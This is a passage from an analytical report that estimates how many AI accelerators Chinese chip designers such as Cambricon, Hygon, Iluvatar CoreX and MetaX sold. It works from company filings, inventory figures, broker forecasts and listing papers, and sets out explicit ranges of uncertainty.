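The implied price rose by 26 per cent from 2024, when it was about 46,600 yuan. Epoch AI suggests that Cambricon had given a steep discount to its dominant customer of 2024, widely thought to be ByteDance, and could charge more once Washington had barred Nvidia's H20 and other large buyers had arrived. This is plausible, but the accounts suggest it isn't the whole explanation. The cost of each accelerator also rose by about 30 per cent, from 20,200 to 26,300 yuan. Greater bargaining power alone should have raised the cloud line's gross margin, but the margin fell slightly, from 56.7 to 55.2 per cent.

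The evidence for the discount is thin. Cambricon sold 929.6 million yuan of goods to its largest customer in 2024, and Epoch AI cites reporting that ByteDance bought about 20,000 chips. If ByteDance was that customer, it paid about 46,500 yuan a chip, almost the same as the other buyers' average. But the 20,000 figure is too rough to show whether there was a discount. The other buyers' average would be about 39,200 yuan a chip if ByteDance bought 19,000 chips, and 58,600 if it bought 21,000.

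### Chips, cards and servers

The error range so far is based on counting every piece in the cloud line as one accelerator, which Cambricon doesn't confirm. The glossary in its 2025 report defines "boards" to include universal baseboards, large circuit boards that hold several accelerator modules. A baseboard with eight modules could count as one piece or as eight. The cloud line also includes complete servers, but the table's only row is labeled as just chips and boards.

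The roll-forward eases some of these doubts, because the gap between output and the sum of sales and additions to stock is only 4,846 pieces. The gap would be much larger if Cambricon counted a chip once when it came back from the packaging plant and again when it went onto a card, so large-scale double counting is unlikely. The small gap also limits how many cards could have gone into Cambricon's servers without appearing as sales, provided the company counted those cards as output.

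If Cambricon left the cards in its servers out of both output and sales, they wouldn't show up in the roll-forward, and server revenue would raise the implied price of the pieces it did count. That price is already at or near the low end of the reported market range, so the number of uncounted accelerators is probably small, though it could be a few thousand.

Counting eight-module baseboards as single pieces could cause a larger error. If the price per accelerator stayed at 46,600 yuan in 2025, about 4,100 such boards would explain the entire apparent price rise, and Cambricon would have sold roughly 139,000 accelerators instead of 110,000.

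Some of the cost figures fit this possibility. Packaging and testing cost about 22 per cent more per piece in 2025 than in 2024, and direct materials about 27 per cent more. Costs would rise like this if the average piece contained more chips, but also if suppliers charged more, and Cambricon reports that purchase prices in China's semiconductor industry have been going up. The market price favours the simpler explanation. At 46,600 yuan, an accelerator would have cost about 52,600 yuan with tax, well below the lowest price reported in September 2025. So 139,000 is better treated as an upper limit than as a likely figure, but anyone making a careful estimate should mention it, because this ambiguity could matter more than every assumption about edge chips.

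Cambricon could remove most of the doubt with one sentence defining a "piece". A stock exchange could ask for that definition in an inquiry letter without requiring the company to name any customer or supplier.

### Estimating 2026

Quarterly reports have no production and sales table, so for 2026 an analyst has to go back to dividing revenue by price. Cambricon's *2026 Third-Quarter Report* (2026), which is unaudited, gives revenue of 9.526 billion yuan for the first nine months. At the 2025 price of 58,760 yuan, this is roughly 162,000 accelerators, almost 50% more than in all of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was 3.531 billion yuan, equivalent to about 60,000 chips. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of about 135,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined would bring Cambricon's sales from the start of 2024 to the end of September 2026 to about 297,000 accelerators.

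Cambricon's employee incentive plan has a revenue target of 13.5 billion yuan for 2026, equivalent to about 230,000 accelerators at the same price. To reach it, the company needs revenue of 3.97 billion yuan in the fourth quarter, about 13 per cent more than in the third.

These projections are much less certain than the 2025 count, because the price could easily have changed:

| Average price | First nine months of 2026 | Full year at 13.5 billion yuan |
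|---|---|---|
| 46,600 yuan (as in 2024) | 205,000 | 290,000 |
| 58,760 yuan (as in 2025) | 162,000 | 230,000 |
| 74,100 yuan (another 26 per cent rise) | 129,000 | 182,000 |

The main reason to expect a change is the Siyuan 690, Cambricon's next accelerator, which Epoch AI expected to enter large-scale production in the second half of 2026. A more advanced chip will probably sell for more, so the same revenue would represent fewer accelerators.

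According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg put Cambricon's 2026 target at 500,000 units, more than twice the 230,000 implied by the revenue target. For both targets to be right, units would have to sell for an average of 27,000 yuan, less than half the 2025 price.

The mix of chips explains part of the difference. At most 300,000 of the 500,000 units were to be Siyuan 590s and 690s, so the revenue estimate should be compared with those. If the other 200,000 were as cheap as edge chips, they would add less than 100 million yuan to revenue, and the 300,000 advanced chips would average about 44,700 yuan each. That is close to the 2024 price, so the two targets could be consistent if Cambricon had planned to cut prices. If the other 200,000 were cheaper data-centre cards, the 590s and 690s would have to sell for even less.

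Timing could account for more of the gap. A production target includes chips that a company finishes late in the year and sells the next year, and Cambricon's inventory had more than doubled to 11.66 billion yuan by the end of September. Cambricon may also have aimed for more chips than its suppliers could deliver. A high price for the 690 would widen the gap, because it would reduce the unit count further.

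For an estimate of chips sold, 230,000 is a better starting point than 500,000 because actual revenue through September is consistent with the lower figure. The annual report due by the end of April 2027 will contain the unit figures needed to check the estimate. If Cambricon reports about 13.5 billion yuan of revenue but far more than 230,000 pieces sold, an analyst will have to work out how many of the extra pieces were edge chips before raising the estimate of accelerators sold.

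## How analysts have read the revenue jumps since 2024

Between annual reports, analysts depend on Cambricon's revenue, which has risen in jumps. Cambricon reported 65 million yuan for the first half of 2024 and 2.88 billion for the first half of 2025. About 0.99 billion yuan, most of the 2024 total, came in the fourth quarter. Revenue stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 billion a quarter from April to December 2025, and jumped by 53 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

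Cambricon had usually paid for the chips long before the quarter in which its revenue jumped, so a jump does not necessarily mean that Chinese factories made many more chips in that quarter. Its balance sheet helps to date the steps before a sale, but it gives no unit figures.

### From wafer order to revenue

A fabless company often has to pay suppliers in advance to secure capacity, and it records this money as prepayments. When the supplier delivers, the amount moves into inventory, first as raw materials and then as work at subcontractors while outside plants package and test the chips. Finished chips stay in inventory until the customer accepts them, and count as goods in transit once Cambricon ships them. Cambricon books revenue on acceptance, along with a receivable if the customer hasn't paid yet. If the customer pays before delivery, Cambricon records a contract liability instead.

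Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, said at an investor briefing in August 2026 that the company books a sale once the customer has signed for or accepted the goods and Cambricon has received the money or gained the right to it. Securities Times reported his remarks in *Cambricon Responds on "Inventory Above 8.2 Billion Yuan"* (2026).

Judging by figures from early 2025, a chip that Cambricon paid for in advance could easily take most of a year to become revenue. By the end of May, the five main suppliers it had prepaid had delivered against only about half of the money prepaid to them at the end of 2024. Over the same five months, Cambricon used up 61 per cent of the inventory that had been less than a year old at the start.

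Cambricon's customers usually sign a yearly framework agreement and then send orders at short notice, so firm orders covered only 5.5 per cent of its inventory at the end of 2024 and 10.6 per cent three months later. A quarter's revenue therefore depends heavily on how much Cambricon decided to buy two or more quarters earlier, when it had to guess demand.

Chip makers order wafers before they sell the finished chips, and this delay matters when analysts link a revenue jump to a political event. Cambricon's revenue rose by 59 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, when Washington barred Nvidia's H20. The ban may have helped Cambricon sell the chips, but the company must have ordered most of the wafers before the ban.

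### What the quarterly accounts show

| End of | Revenue in the quarter | Inventory | Prepayments | Receivables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.99 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| December 2025 | 1.89 | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| March 2026 | 2.88 | 4.50 | 1.89 | 1.22 |
| June 2026 | 3.11 | 8.25 | 2.91 | 0.22 |
| September 2026 | 3.53 | 11.66 | 3.04 | 0.94 |

(All figures are in billions of yuan, and those for March 2026 are worked back from the changes between March and June.)

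Cambricon's revenue jumped in the first quarter of 2026, but its inventory fell by about 0.45 billion yuan because it was selling stock it had built up earlier. Inventory had grown by 1.2 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2025, when revenue rose by only 9 per cent. Prepayments more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and the goods Cambricon had paid for began to arrive about one quarter later. Inventory rose by 3.75 billion yuan in the second quarter, according to a broker's note summarised in CFi.CN's *Cambricon's Inventory Jumps to 8.2 Billion* (2026).

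An analyst can estimate how much Cambricon received from suppliers and subcontractors by adding the change in inventory to the cost of goods sold. With a gross margin of 55 to 56 per cent, this gives about 2.1 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2025, then 0.9, 5.1 and 5.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Cash payments for purchases also rose, to 4.08 billion in the second quarter, 2.16 billion more than in the first, according to another note summarised in CFi.CN's *Cambricon's Q2 Prepayments Up 1 Billion* (2026). So the big increase in supply came between April and June 2026, when revenue grew by just 8 per cent, whereas an analyst looking only at revenue would have placed it in the first quarter, when the inflow was lowest.

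Receivables give a rough idea of when in a quarter customers accepted their chips. Cambricon's largest customer owed it 654 million yuan at the end of March 2025 and had paid nearly all of it by the end of May. If others pay as fast, the receivables at the end of a quarter come mostly from sales in its last weeks. Cambricon's receivables equalled 37 per cent of the quarter's sales, including 13 per cent value-added tax, at the end of March 2026, 6 per cent at the end of June and 24 per cent at the end of September. Cambricon probably delivered little on credit in late June, though customers may also have switched to paying on delivery.

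Investors at the August briefing also asked about revenue recognition, and Chen replied by restating the accounting rule. Securities Times calculated that Cambricon had collected 4.29 billion yuan from customers in the second quarter, 1.18 billion more than its revenue. Tax and payments for earlier deliveries account for the gap. Revenue with tax was about 3.52 billion, and receivables fell by 1.0 billion. The total of 4.5 billion is slightly more than Cambricon collected, so there is no sign of a large block of unbooked sales. If the extra 1.18 billion had instead been payment for chips that customers already had but Cambricon hadn't yet booked, an estimate based on revenue would have missed about 20,000 accelerators at the 2025 price.

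Contract liabilities are much less useful for this company. They were below 1 million yuan at the end of both 2024 and 2025, even though revenue was about to jump both times. By September 2026 they had risen to 141 million yuan, enough to pay for about 2,400 accelerators. A few buyers may have started to pay deposits, but this doesn't show how many chips the others intend to buy.

### What the inventory contains

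Inventory worth a billion yuan could be chips ready to ship or wafers awaiting memory. Chen told investors that raw materials and work at subcontractors accounted for most of the increase in inventory in the first half of 2026. A note summarised in CFi.CN's *Cambricon's Results Surge by More Than 100%* (2026) likewise reports that these two categories made up most of the 8.25 billion yuan of inventory held in June, with very few finished goods.

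For a chip designer, raw materials would normally include processed wafers, memory and other bought-in parts. Cambricon's stock of these shows that it has secured some of what it needs, but buyers may not receive the resulting chips for several months. Cambricon may also be holding parts it doesn't plan to use soon, because it says in its 2025 annual report that it is responding to rising material prices partly through strategic stocking.

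Inventory at subcontractors is closer to sale than raw materials are, because Cambricon has already sent the parts out for processing. At the end of 2024, it made up 69 per cent of inventory before write-downs, while raw materials made up 19 per cent. Much of that subcontracted stock became revenue in the first half of 2025. The increase in inventory during 2025 came mainly from raw materials.

Only finished goods and goods in transit contain accelerators that belong in a national stock. At the end of 2025 they made up about a tenth of Cambricon's inventory. If the share was the same in June 2026, they were worth about 0.82 billion yuan, or some 31,000 accelerators at the 2025 cost, though the note's description suggests fewer. Finished goods are chips Cambricon has made but not yet shipped, and they could point to weak demand if they pile up. Goods in transit usually become revenue soon,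 unless the customer rejects them.

### Turning inventory into a number of chips

Cambricon's inventory in September 2026 was 11.66 billion yuan. At the 2025 cost of about 26,300 yuan per accelerator, that is the equivalent of about 440,000 accelerators, nearly three times the roughly 162,000 that Cambricon sold in the first nine months of 2026.

This calculation helps gauge the size of the stockpile, but it shouldn't be used to forecast sales. The cost per chip has probably changed. If it rose by another 30 per cent in 2026, as it did in 2025, the same inventory would be enough for about 340,000 chips. If the new Siyuan 690 and more expensive memory doubled the cost, the inventory would cover only 220,000.

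Unfinished material, however, raises the estimate. Packaging, testing and other manufacturing made up about 16 per cent of the cost of an accelerator in 2025. If Cambricon had not yet spent any of that on the stock it held in September, the material would be enough for about 525,000 chips.

Both calculations assume that the parts are in stock in the right proportions. A company with dies for 400,000 accelerators but memory for 200,000 can finish only 200,000, whatever its inventory is worth. Some parts may also never become products, because a new model could make an older model's parts obsolete, and Cambricon would then have to write them off.

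Past years give a rough idea of how much of the stock is likely to sell. Cambricon's inventory and prepayments totaled 2.55 billion yuan at the end of 2024, and its cost of sales in 2025 was 2.91 billion. The total was 5.69 billion at the end of 2025, and cost of sales in 2026 will be about 6.0 billion if the company reaches its revenue target of 13.5 billion. In both cases, cost of sales is slightly higher than inventory and prepayments at the start of the year. The match was worse a year earlier, when inventory and prepayments were 0.25 billion at the end of 2023 and cost of sales in 2024 was 0.51 billion. Two close matches aren't enough to establish a rule, and Cambricon has never held nearly as much unfinished material as it does now.

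### How the forecasts turned out

Brokers forecast revenue rather than chip counts, but any error in a forecast carries over to a chip count based on it. In August 2025, when first-half results were already known, Donghai Securities (2025) raised its forecast of Cambricon's full-year revenue from 8.44 to 8.69 billion yuan. Actual revenue was 6.50 billion, so the forecast was 34 per cent too high. For the second half alone, the forecast implied revenue of 5.81 billion, which was 61 per cent above the actual 3.62 billion. At the 2025 price, an analyst who relied on the forecast would have counted about 37,000 accelerators that Cambricon never sold.

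Cambricon's own guidance was better. That month the company forecast revenue of 5 to 7 billion yuan (Yicai, *Cambricon's Shares Tumble After Chinese AI Chip Firm Flags Risks*), and the result was well inside this wide range. In the same filing, it warned that its share price, at more than 5,000 times earnings, might have become detached from fundamentals. Goldman Sachs had recently raised its 12-month price target by half, to 1,835 yuan. The shares closed at 1,124 yuan on 10 August 2026 (Zheng, 2026, *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double*). In May, Cambricon had issued 4.9 new shares for every ten existing ones, so this close was equivalent to about 1,675 yuan before the issue, 9 per cent below Goldman's target.

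Zhang, Lin and Wang (2026), analysts at Huatai Securities, made the most accurate forecast. They predicted 6.502 billion yuan for 2025, less than 0.1 per cent above the result. It was also the easiest forecast to make, because they published it in February 2026, when the year was over and three of its quarterly results were public.

No forecast for 2026 can be fully checked until the annual report appears, but revenue for the first nine months, 9.53 billion yuan, shows how much more Cambricon must earn to meet each one. Huatai repeated its estimate in March in *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026). Donghai had cut its own estimate by then, and Fang and Dong (2026) put that estimate at 14.54 billion yuan in *Cambricon: High Full-Year Growth*.

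| Forecast for 2026 | Full-year revenue (billion yuan) | Needed in the fourth quarter | Increase on the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon's incentive-plan target | 13.5 | 3.97 | 13% |
| Fang and Dong, March 2026 | 14.54 | 5.01 | 42% |
| Note in CFi.CN, August 2026 | 15.81 | 6.28 | 78% |
| Donghai Securities, August 2025 | 16.60 | 7.07 | 100% |
| Note in CFi.CN, August 2026 | 16.6 | 7.07 | 100% |
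| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 16.87 | 7.34 | 108% |

The largest quarter-on-quarter rise since the start of 2025 has been 59 per cent. Fang and Dong's forecast is therefore still possible, but the higher forecasts would require a larger rise than that. If revenue grows by 13.5 per cent in the fourth quarter, as it did in the third, the year's total will be about 13.5 billion yuan, and Huatai's forecast will be 25 per cent too high.

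Chen has been more cautious in public. He gave no figure when an investor asked in April about the chance of reaching a revenue milestone in 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Can we achieve a hundred billion in revenue this year?* (2026). The "hundred billion" in the title is almost certainly a mistranslation of the Chinese for "ten billion".

The brokers' forecasts were less accurate for inventory than for revenue. Fang and Dong expected Cambricon to hold 5.19 billion yuan of inventory at the end of 2026, but by September the company held more than twice that.

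### Demand, stockpiling or a bottleneck

Most brokers have treated the growing inventory as good news. Fang and Dong wrote that Cambricon was stocking up early to guard against uncertainty, and that the increase indirectly reflected a growing order book. Huatai Securities took it as a sign that supply was improving. The large inflow of goods since April 2026 supports Huatai's view. The evidence for a link to orders is weaker, because firm orders covered little of the stock when Cambricon last disclosed the share. That stock did sell, but Cambricon had built it up in expectation of future orders.

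Other commentators have focused on the risk in Cambricon's inventory. Bu (2026) pointed out in *Cambricon's First-Half Revenue and Profit Both Double* that inventory had reached 45 per cent of total assets in June, a high share for a chip designer, and could lose value if demand changed. By September the share was 52 per cent. Li (2026) wrote in *AI Chip Demand Keeps Growing* that an important test is whether Cambricon can turn this inventory into revenue and cash. Cambricon reported a net profit of 3.71 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026 but only 0.23 billion yuan of cash from operations.

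Morgan Stanley cut its target price for Cambricon in August after a supply-chain survey suggested that the company was delivering less than expected, possibly because of slow capacity ramp-up and memory supply (Caixin, 2026, *Cambricon's First-Half Net Profit Doubles*). The June accounts fit a bottleneck well, since they show a great deal of unfinished material, few finished chips and hardly any recent deliveries awaiting payment. Revenue still reached a record in the third quarter, so any bottleneck had not stopped growth. But inventory rose by another 3.4 billion yuan in the same period, which suggests that Cambricon was still taking in parts much faster than it could deliver chips.

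Customers may also have stockpiled chips in case supplies ran short, which would raise sales now and lower them later. Cambricon's accounts provide some evidence that it has not inflated its results by pushing unwanted chips onto distributors, since direct sales made up 99 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and customers have generally paid quickly. However, willing buyers could still pay on time and leave the chips in a warehouse, and the vendor's accounts would not show this. Stockpiling would not affect a count of China's stock, since the chips are in the country either way, but it would make sales a poor measure of the computing power in use.

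Another possible explanation for the stockpile is Cambricon's own revenue target. On the day of its third-quarter results, the company reminded investors that it aims for a total of at least 100 billion yuan of revenue from 2026 to 2028, according to Zheng (2026), in *Cambricon's Revenue and Net Profit Both Double in the First Three Quarters*. If 2026 brings in 13.5 billion, revenue over the next two years will have to average 10.8 billion a quarter, three times the latest quarterly figure. At the current margin, the goods behind those sales would cost about 4.8 billion yuan a quarter, close to the roughly 5 billion a quarter that Cambricon has been taking in since April. The company appears to be buying at the pace its plan requires, though this is better evidence of management's confidence than of customers' orders.

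Cambricon can't keep buying at this rate for long unless sales rise. It has financed much of the build-up with bills, which are written promises to pay suppliers later. These grew from 0.35 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 4.97 billion in September 2026, more than the 4.37 billion it held in cash and short-term investments. Chinese commercial bills run for at most six months, so all of these will fall due by the end of March 2027. Results for the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027 are due by the end of April. If the material bought since April 2026 is being made into accelerators on schedule, revenue should rise steeply in those two quarters. If revenue stays near 3.5 billion yuan while inventory keeps growing, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of parts or an overestimate of demand.

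## Hygon, the newly listed designers and chips made for internal use

Hygon's revenue in 2025 was 14.38 billion yuan, more than twice Cambricon's, but outsiders can't estimate how many accelerators it sold even to within a factor of ten. It sells CPUs that use the x86 instruction set, like Intel's and AMD's, and DCU accelerators, which have an architecture similar to a graphics processor's and high-bandwidth memory in the package. Hygon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) combines the two under "high-end processors", which brought in all but 15 million yuan of its revenue.

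Unlike Cambricon's edge chips, Hygon's CPUs earn billions, so a small error about them becomes a large error about the accelerators.

### A ratio in place of units

The production and sales table in Hygon's report has one row and no unit figures, only the ratio of chips sold to chips made. This was 98.84 per cent in 2025, up 23.49 percentage points from 2024. The 2024 ratio was therefore 75.35 per cent, so Hygon made about 133 chips for every 100 it sold that year, and about 101 for every 100 in 2025. If Hygon disclosed either output or sales for one of those years, readers could calculate the other, but both figures would still include CPUs.

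The regional breakdown is more useful. Hygon reports no sales outside China, so an analyst has no direct exports to subtract. But its domestic figure includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so a count of chips on the mainland would have to exclude any that stayed in those three places.

Hygon's costs weakly suggest that DCUs made up more of its sales in 2025. The cost of materials in the chips it sold rose by 126 per cent, while the cost of packaging and testing rose by 45 per cent and revenue by 57 per cent. A shift from CPUs to DCUs would raise the cost of materials fastest, because DCUs use expensive high-bandwidth memory. Hygon itself attributes the increase to higher material prices and a shortage of packaging capacity, and higher prices probably explain much of it. But if Hygon had sold 57 per cent more chips in the same mix, and paid 27 per cent more for the materials in each (the increase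 per piece at Cambricon), its cost of materials would have doubled. It instead rose to 2.26 times its 2024 level. The evidence is weak because Hygon doesn't disclose how many more chips it sold.

### The last official count

Hygon gave the Shanghai exchange a DCU count in March 2022, while it was applying to list. The exchange had asked whether customers with ties to Hygon were paying fair prices, and the company could only answer by giving prices and quantities. According to Hygon's *Reply to the Second-Round Inquiry Letter* (2022), it sold 14,000 DCUs in 2021 to a related server maker, "Company A", for 238.9 million yuan. The average price was about 19,300 yuan with value-added tax, or 17,070 without it.

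These were Hygon's first DCU sales, and only Company A had finished adapting its servers to the new chip, so 14,000 is probably close to the total for the year. Hygon's revenue for 2021 was 2.31 billion yuan, according to its listing notice in *China Securities Journal* (2022), so DCUs brought in about 10 per cent of it.

To show that the price was fair, Hygon compared the DCU with Nvidia's A100 (about 50,000 yuan), AMD's MI100 (about 32,000 yuan) and an unnamed AI chip company's accelerator (about 18,500 yuan). It said the DCU was slightly weaker than the two American chips on some measures.

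The same reply also gives the number of CPUs that Company A bought, which makes it possible to compare the two products:

| Sold to Company A | Chips (rounded) | Revenue (million yuan) | Average price without tax (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, 2019 | 29,000 | 118.9 | 4,100 |
| CPUs, 2020 | 109,000 | 570.5 | 5,230 |
| CPUs, 2021 | 331,000 | 1,284.7 | 3,880 |
| DCUs, 2021 | 14,000 | 238.9 | 17,070 |

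DCUs made up 4 per cent of the chips that Company A bought in 2021 and 16 per cent of the money it spent. Counting all 345,000 chips as accelerators would overstate the number of accelerators by a factor of 25.

In principle, an analyst who knew Hygon's total unit sales and both average prices could separate the two products:

number of DCUs = (revenue − CPU price × total chips) ÷ (DCU price − CPU price)

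With the 2021 prices in the table, the formula correctly gives about 14,000 DCUs. Using the 2020 average CPU price of 5,230 yuan instead would give about minus 24,000. So even if Hygon started publishing unit counts, they would be of little use without a good CPU price for the same year.

The average price of Hygon's CPUs is hard to estimate because prices vary so much between models. In 2021 it sold a low-end model for as little as 648 yuan on one project, while the list price of its 7280 was 25,110 yuan, more than the price of a DCU. The average can therefore change a lot when customers buy a different mix of models, even if no individual price changes.

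### The largest customer and Sugon

Hygon's five largest customers accounted for 90.28 per cent of its sales in 2025. The largest bought 8.149 billion yuan of chips, or 56.68 per cent of sales. The annual report identifies it only as a related party.

The audited accounts show that this customer was again Company A. Lixin's *Audit Report* on Hygon (2026) puts direct sales to Company A and the businesses it controls at 8.140 billion yuan. Another 9.0 million yuan of chips reached them through distributors. The total matches the annual report's figure for the largest customer's purchases to the nearest hundred yuan.

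On the same basis, Company A bought 3.689 billion yuan of chips in 2024. Its purchases rose by 4.46 billion yuan in 2025, which accounts for about 86 per cent of Hygon's growth that year. Sales to everyone else rose by only 14 per cent. Hygon attributes Company A's increase to purchases for a "special project" but doesn't say whether the project used CPUs, DCUs or both.

Company A is probably Zhongke Kekong, a server maker founded in 2017 with money from investors in the city of Kunshan. One sentence in the 2022 reply's passage about Company A uses Kekong's name instead, apparently by mistake. The reply also says that Kekong's chairman controlled Haifu Tianding, one of Hygon's main shareholders. This fits the 2025 accounts, which describe Company A as linked to the person who controls a large shareholder. Hygon could have used "Company A" for a different company in the 2025 accounts, but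 the matching description makes that unlikely.

Sugon, a well-known maker of servers and supercomputers, is Hygon's largest shareholder, and its president sits on Hygon's board. It is almost certainly the "Company D" in Hygon's 2025 accounts, because the two shareholdings match. *Domestic CPU Leader* (Miao and Zhang, 2022) gives Sugon's stake before the listing as 32.10 per cent, or about 650 million shares. At the end of 2025 Hygon owed Company D an interim dividend of 58.49 million yuan, which at 0.09 yuan a share is also about 650 million shares.

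Company D doesn't appear among the related buyers in 2024 or 2025, but it does appear as a supplier. Hygon bought about 693 million yuan of goods and services from it in 2025, mostly technical services and processing, up from about 117 million yuan in 2024.

The 2022 reply suggests how Sugon stopped being a buyer. Company D and its subsidiaries bought 212 million yuan of CPUs in 2019, when the United States put both Company D and Hygon on the Entity List, and bought none in the next two years. Sugon sold its 30 per cent stake in Kekong in June 2019, and Hygon began selling to Company A in the second half of that year. The recorded buyer therefore changed from one related server maker to another soon after the American sanctions, and an analyst who looked only for Sugon's purchases would have missed most of Hygon's sales to related parties.

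In May 2025 Hygon announced a plan to absorb Sugon through a share exchange. It dropped the plan in December, citing the size of the deal, the number of parties and changed market conditions. The merger would have made Hygon's chips harder to count, because any chip that went into a Sugon server would have been an internal transfer, and the merged company's accounts would have shown only the sale of the finished server.

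Company A's advance payments also give some indication of Hygon's future sales. At the end of 2025 it had paid Hygon 2.00 billion yuan for chips not yet delivered, which was 99 per cent of Hygon's contract liabilities and more than twice the amount a year earlier. Cambricon had received almost no such payments before its own revenue jumped. Company A also owed Hygon 2.19 billion yuan at the end of 2025 for chips it had already received, so the advance payment doesn't mean it generally pays early.

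### A low and a high count

An estimate of Hygon's DCU sales needs two numbers that the company doesn't publish for 2025, the revenue from DCUs and their average price.

The low estimate of DCU revenue, 1.49 billion yuan, assumes that DCUs still brought in the same share of revenue as in 2021. This is probably too low, given how much demand for AI chips has grown since. The middle estimate, 4.46 billion yuan, equals the whole increase in Company A's purchases. The high estimate assumes that Company A bought only DCUs. Actual DCU revenue could be higher, since other customers buy DCUs too, but Company A certainly bought many CPUs in the past and probably still does.

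The lowest price is the 17,070 yuan from 2021. In *Domestic High-End Processors Take Off* (September 2022), Wang Xiangjie of Southwest Securities forecast that the price would pass 20,000 yuan as the second generation of DCUs entered production. If that figure includes tax, as Hygon's 19,300 yuan did, it is about 17,700 yuan before tax. Hygon has improved the chip since then and probably charges more for it. The highest price in the table is the 58,760 yuan that Cambricon earned per accelerator in 2025, and 35,000 yuan is simply a point between the two.

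| Assumed DCU revenue in 2025 | At 17,070 yuan | At 35,000 yuan | At 58,760 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 billion yuan (same share as in 2021) | 87,000 | 42,000 | 25,000 |
| 4.46 billion (increase in Company A's purchases) | 261,000 | 127,000 | 76,000 |
| 8.15 billion (all of Company A's purchases) | 477,000 | 233,000 | 139,000 |

The high count is 19 times the low one. For Cambricon, deliberately extreme assumptions about edge chips changed the count by only about 6 per cent either way.

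Hygon's costs make the top of the range doubtful. In 2025 it spent 3.84 billion yuan on materials, packaging and testing for all the chips it sold. If 477,000 of them had been DCUs, Hygon could have spent at most about 8,060 yuan on each, even if its CPUs had cost nothing. Cambricon's accelerators cost it about 26,300 yuan each that year. If a DCU cost as much, the 3.84 billion yuan would have paid for only 146,000 DCUs.

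A DCU may well cost less to make than Cambricon's chip, so the number of DCUs could be higher than 146,000. But Hygon must have spent a good part of the money on CPUs. Given both costs and prices, roughly 50,000 to 150,000 DCUs seems more likely than either end of the table. This is still a guess that depends heavily on another company's costs, so a careful estimate of the national stock should also give the full range.

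A royalty payment seems at first to narrow the range. Hygon developed its CPUs from technology licensed by AMD, and according to the 2022 reply, AMD receives a percentage of the sales of a subsidiary, Hygon Integrated. In 2025 Hygon recorded 585.5 million yuan of these fees to "Company G", a minority shareholder in one of its subsidiaries and almost certainly AMD. The fees equalled 5.0 per cent of Hygon Integrated's revenue of 11.71 billion yuan.

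The 2021 figures suggest that Hygon may pay AMD a royalty on DCUs as well as CPUs. AMD's fee for that year was 109.7 million yuan, which is 5 per cent of 2.19 billion, but Hygon's revenue excluding DCUs was only 2.07 billion. Alternatively, Hygon may have paid the 9 per cent rate that also appears in the licence terms on some CPUs. If the royalty applied only to CPUs, the fee would put a useful limit on estimates of DCU sales. The exchange could resolve this by asking Hygon which products the royalty covers.

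Hygon's figures for 2026 don't help separate its products. Its revenue for the first nine months was 14.955 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, according to *China Securities Journal*'s *Domestic AI Chip Leader's Earnings Rise 147%* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was 5.856 billion, 16 per cent more than in the second quarter, but net profit fell by 6 per cent. If the DCU shares and prices in the table still applied, Hygon would have sold between 26,000 and 497,000 DCUs in those nine months.

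Adding 2025 gives a range of about 52,000 to 974,000 accelerators over 21 months. The gap is about three times the number of accelerators Cambricon sold from the start of 2024 to September 2026. Hygon could remove nearly all of this uncertainty by reporting its single product line as two.

### What an application to list brings out

Hygon's documents show why an analyst looking for unit figures should start with a company's listing papers rather than its latest annual report. To list, a company has to satisfy the exchange's examiners, who often ask whether revenue grew because it sold more or charged more, and whether a related customer paid the same price as others. A good answer to either question needs unit figures. Once listed, the company can fill in the standard annual form, and the exchange asks more questions only if something in it raises doubts.

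Listing papers also cover several years on the same basis. Hygon's 2022 reply gives sales to its main related customers for 2019, 2020 and 2021, with the models, quantities and prices for some projects. An annual report usually compares only two or three years and describes products more broadly.

Enflame, a Shanghai designer of AI accelerators, has been through the same process. The exchange sent it questions on 11 February 2026, starting with its products and competition. Enflame worked through them with its investment bank, lawyers and auditor, and answered in April in its *Reply to the Review Inquiry Letter* (2026). The reply uses a separate typeface for the prospectus passages that Enflame changed as a result. The first version of a prospectus may lack figures that the examiners later obtained, so an analyst should read the latest version together with the replies.

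Listing papers go out of date quickly. Hygon's revenue in 2025 was more than six times that of 2021, the year of its last DCU count. A prospectus with data up to mid-2025 has the same problem, because sales in this market can double in a year.

How much a chip maker discloses after listing depends partly on where it lists. Moore Threads and MetaX must publish a production and sales table, but that doesn't guarantee a unit count, since Hygon must publish one too and its table gives only a ratio. Iluvatar CoreX and Biren, two other accelerator designers, chose to list in Hong Kong, which doesn't require the table.

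Iluvatar CoreX listed in January 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* divides chip revenue between the TG series, for training AI models, and the ZK series, for running them. This split is more useful than Hygon's, and the report's growth rates also give approximate revenue for 2024. The last two columns below show how many chips the 2025 revenue would represent at the lowest and highest prices from the Hygon table, though Iluvatar's own prices could lie outside that range.

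| Iluvatar product line | Revenue in 2024 (million yuan, derived) | Revenue in 2025 (million yuan) | Chips in 2025 at 17,070 yuan | Chips in 2025 at 58,760 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TG (training) | 269 | 583.7 | 34,200 | 9,900 |
| ZK (inference) | 100 | 338.9 | 19,900 | 5,800 |
| Both | 370 | 922.6 | 54,000 | 15,700 |

The ZK series includes chips for use outside data centres, which don't belong in a count of accelerators, so the figure may be too high. But the table also omits the chips in complete servers and clusters, which earned Iluvatar another 96.1 million yuan. Even an error of 40,000 chips here would affect a national total much less than the uncertainty about Hygon.

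MetaX is growing faster. *China Securities Journal* reported that the company expected revenue of 2.54 to 3.11 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, at least twice as much as a year earlier. If all of it came from accelerators, the same two prices would give anything from 43,000 to 182,000 chips. Most of that range comes from the difference between the prices, since the revenue forecast varies by only about a fifth. Knowing MetaX's average price would therefore improve the estimate far more than knowing its final revenue.

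### Chips that no outside customer buys

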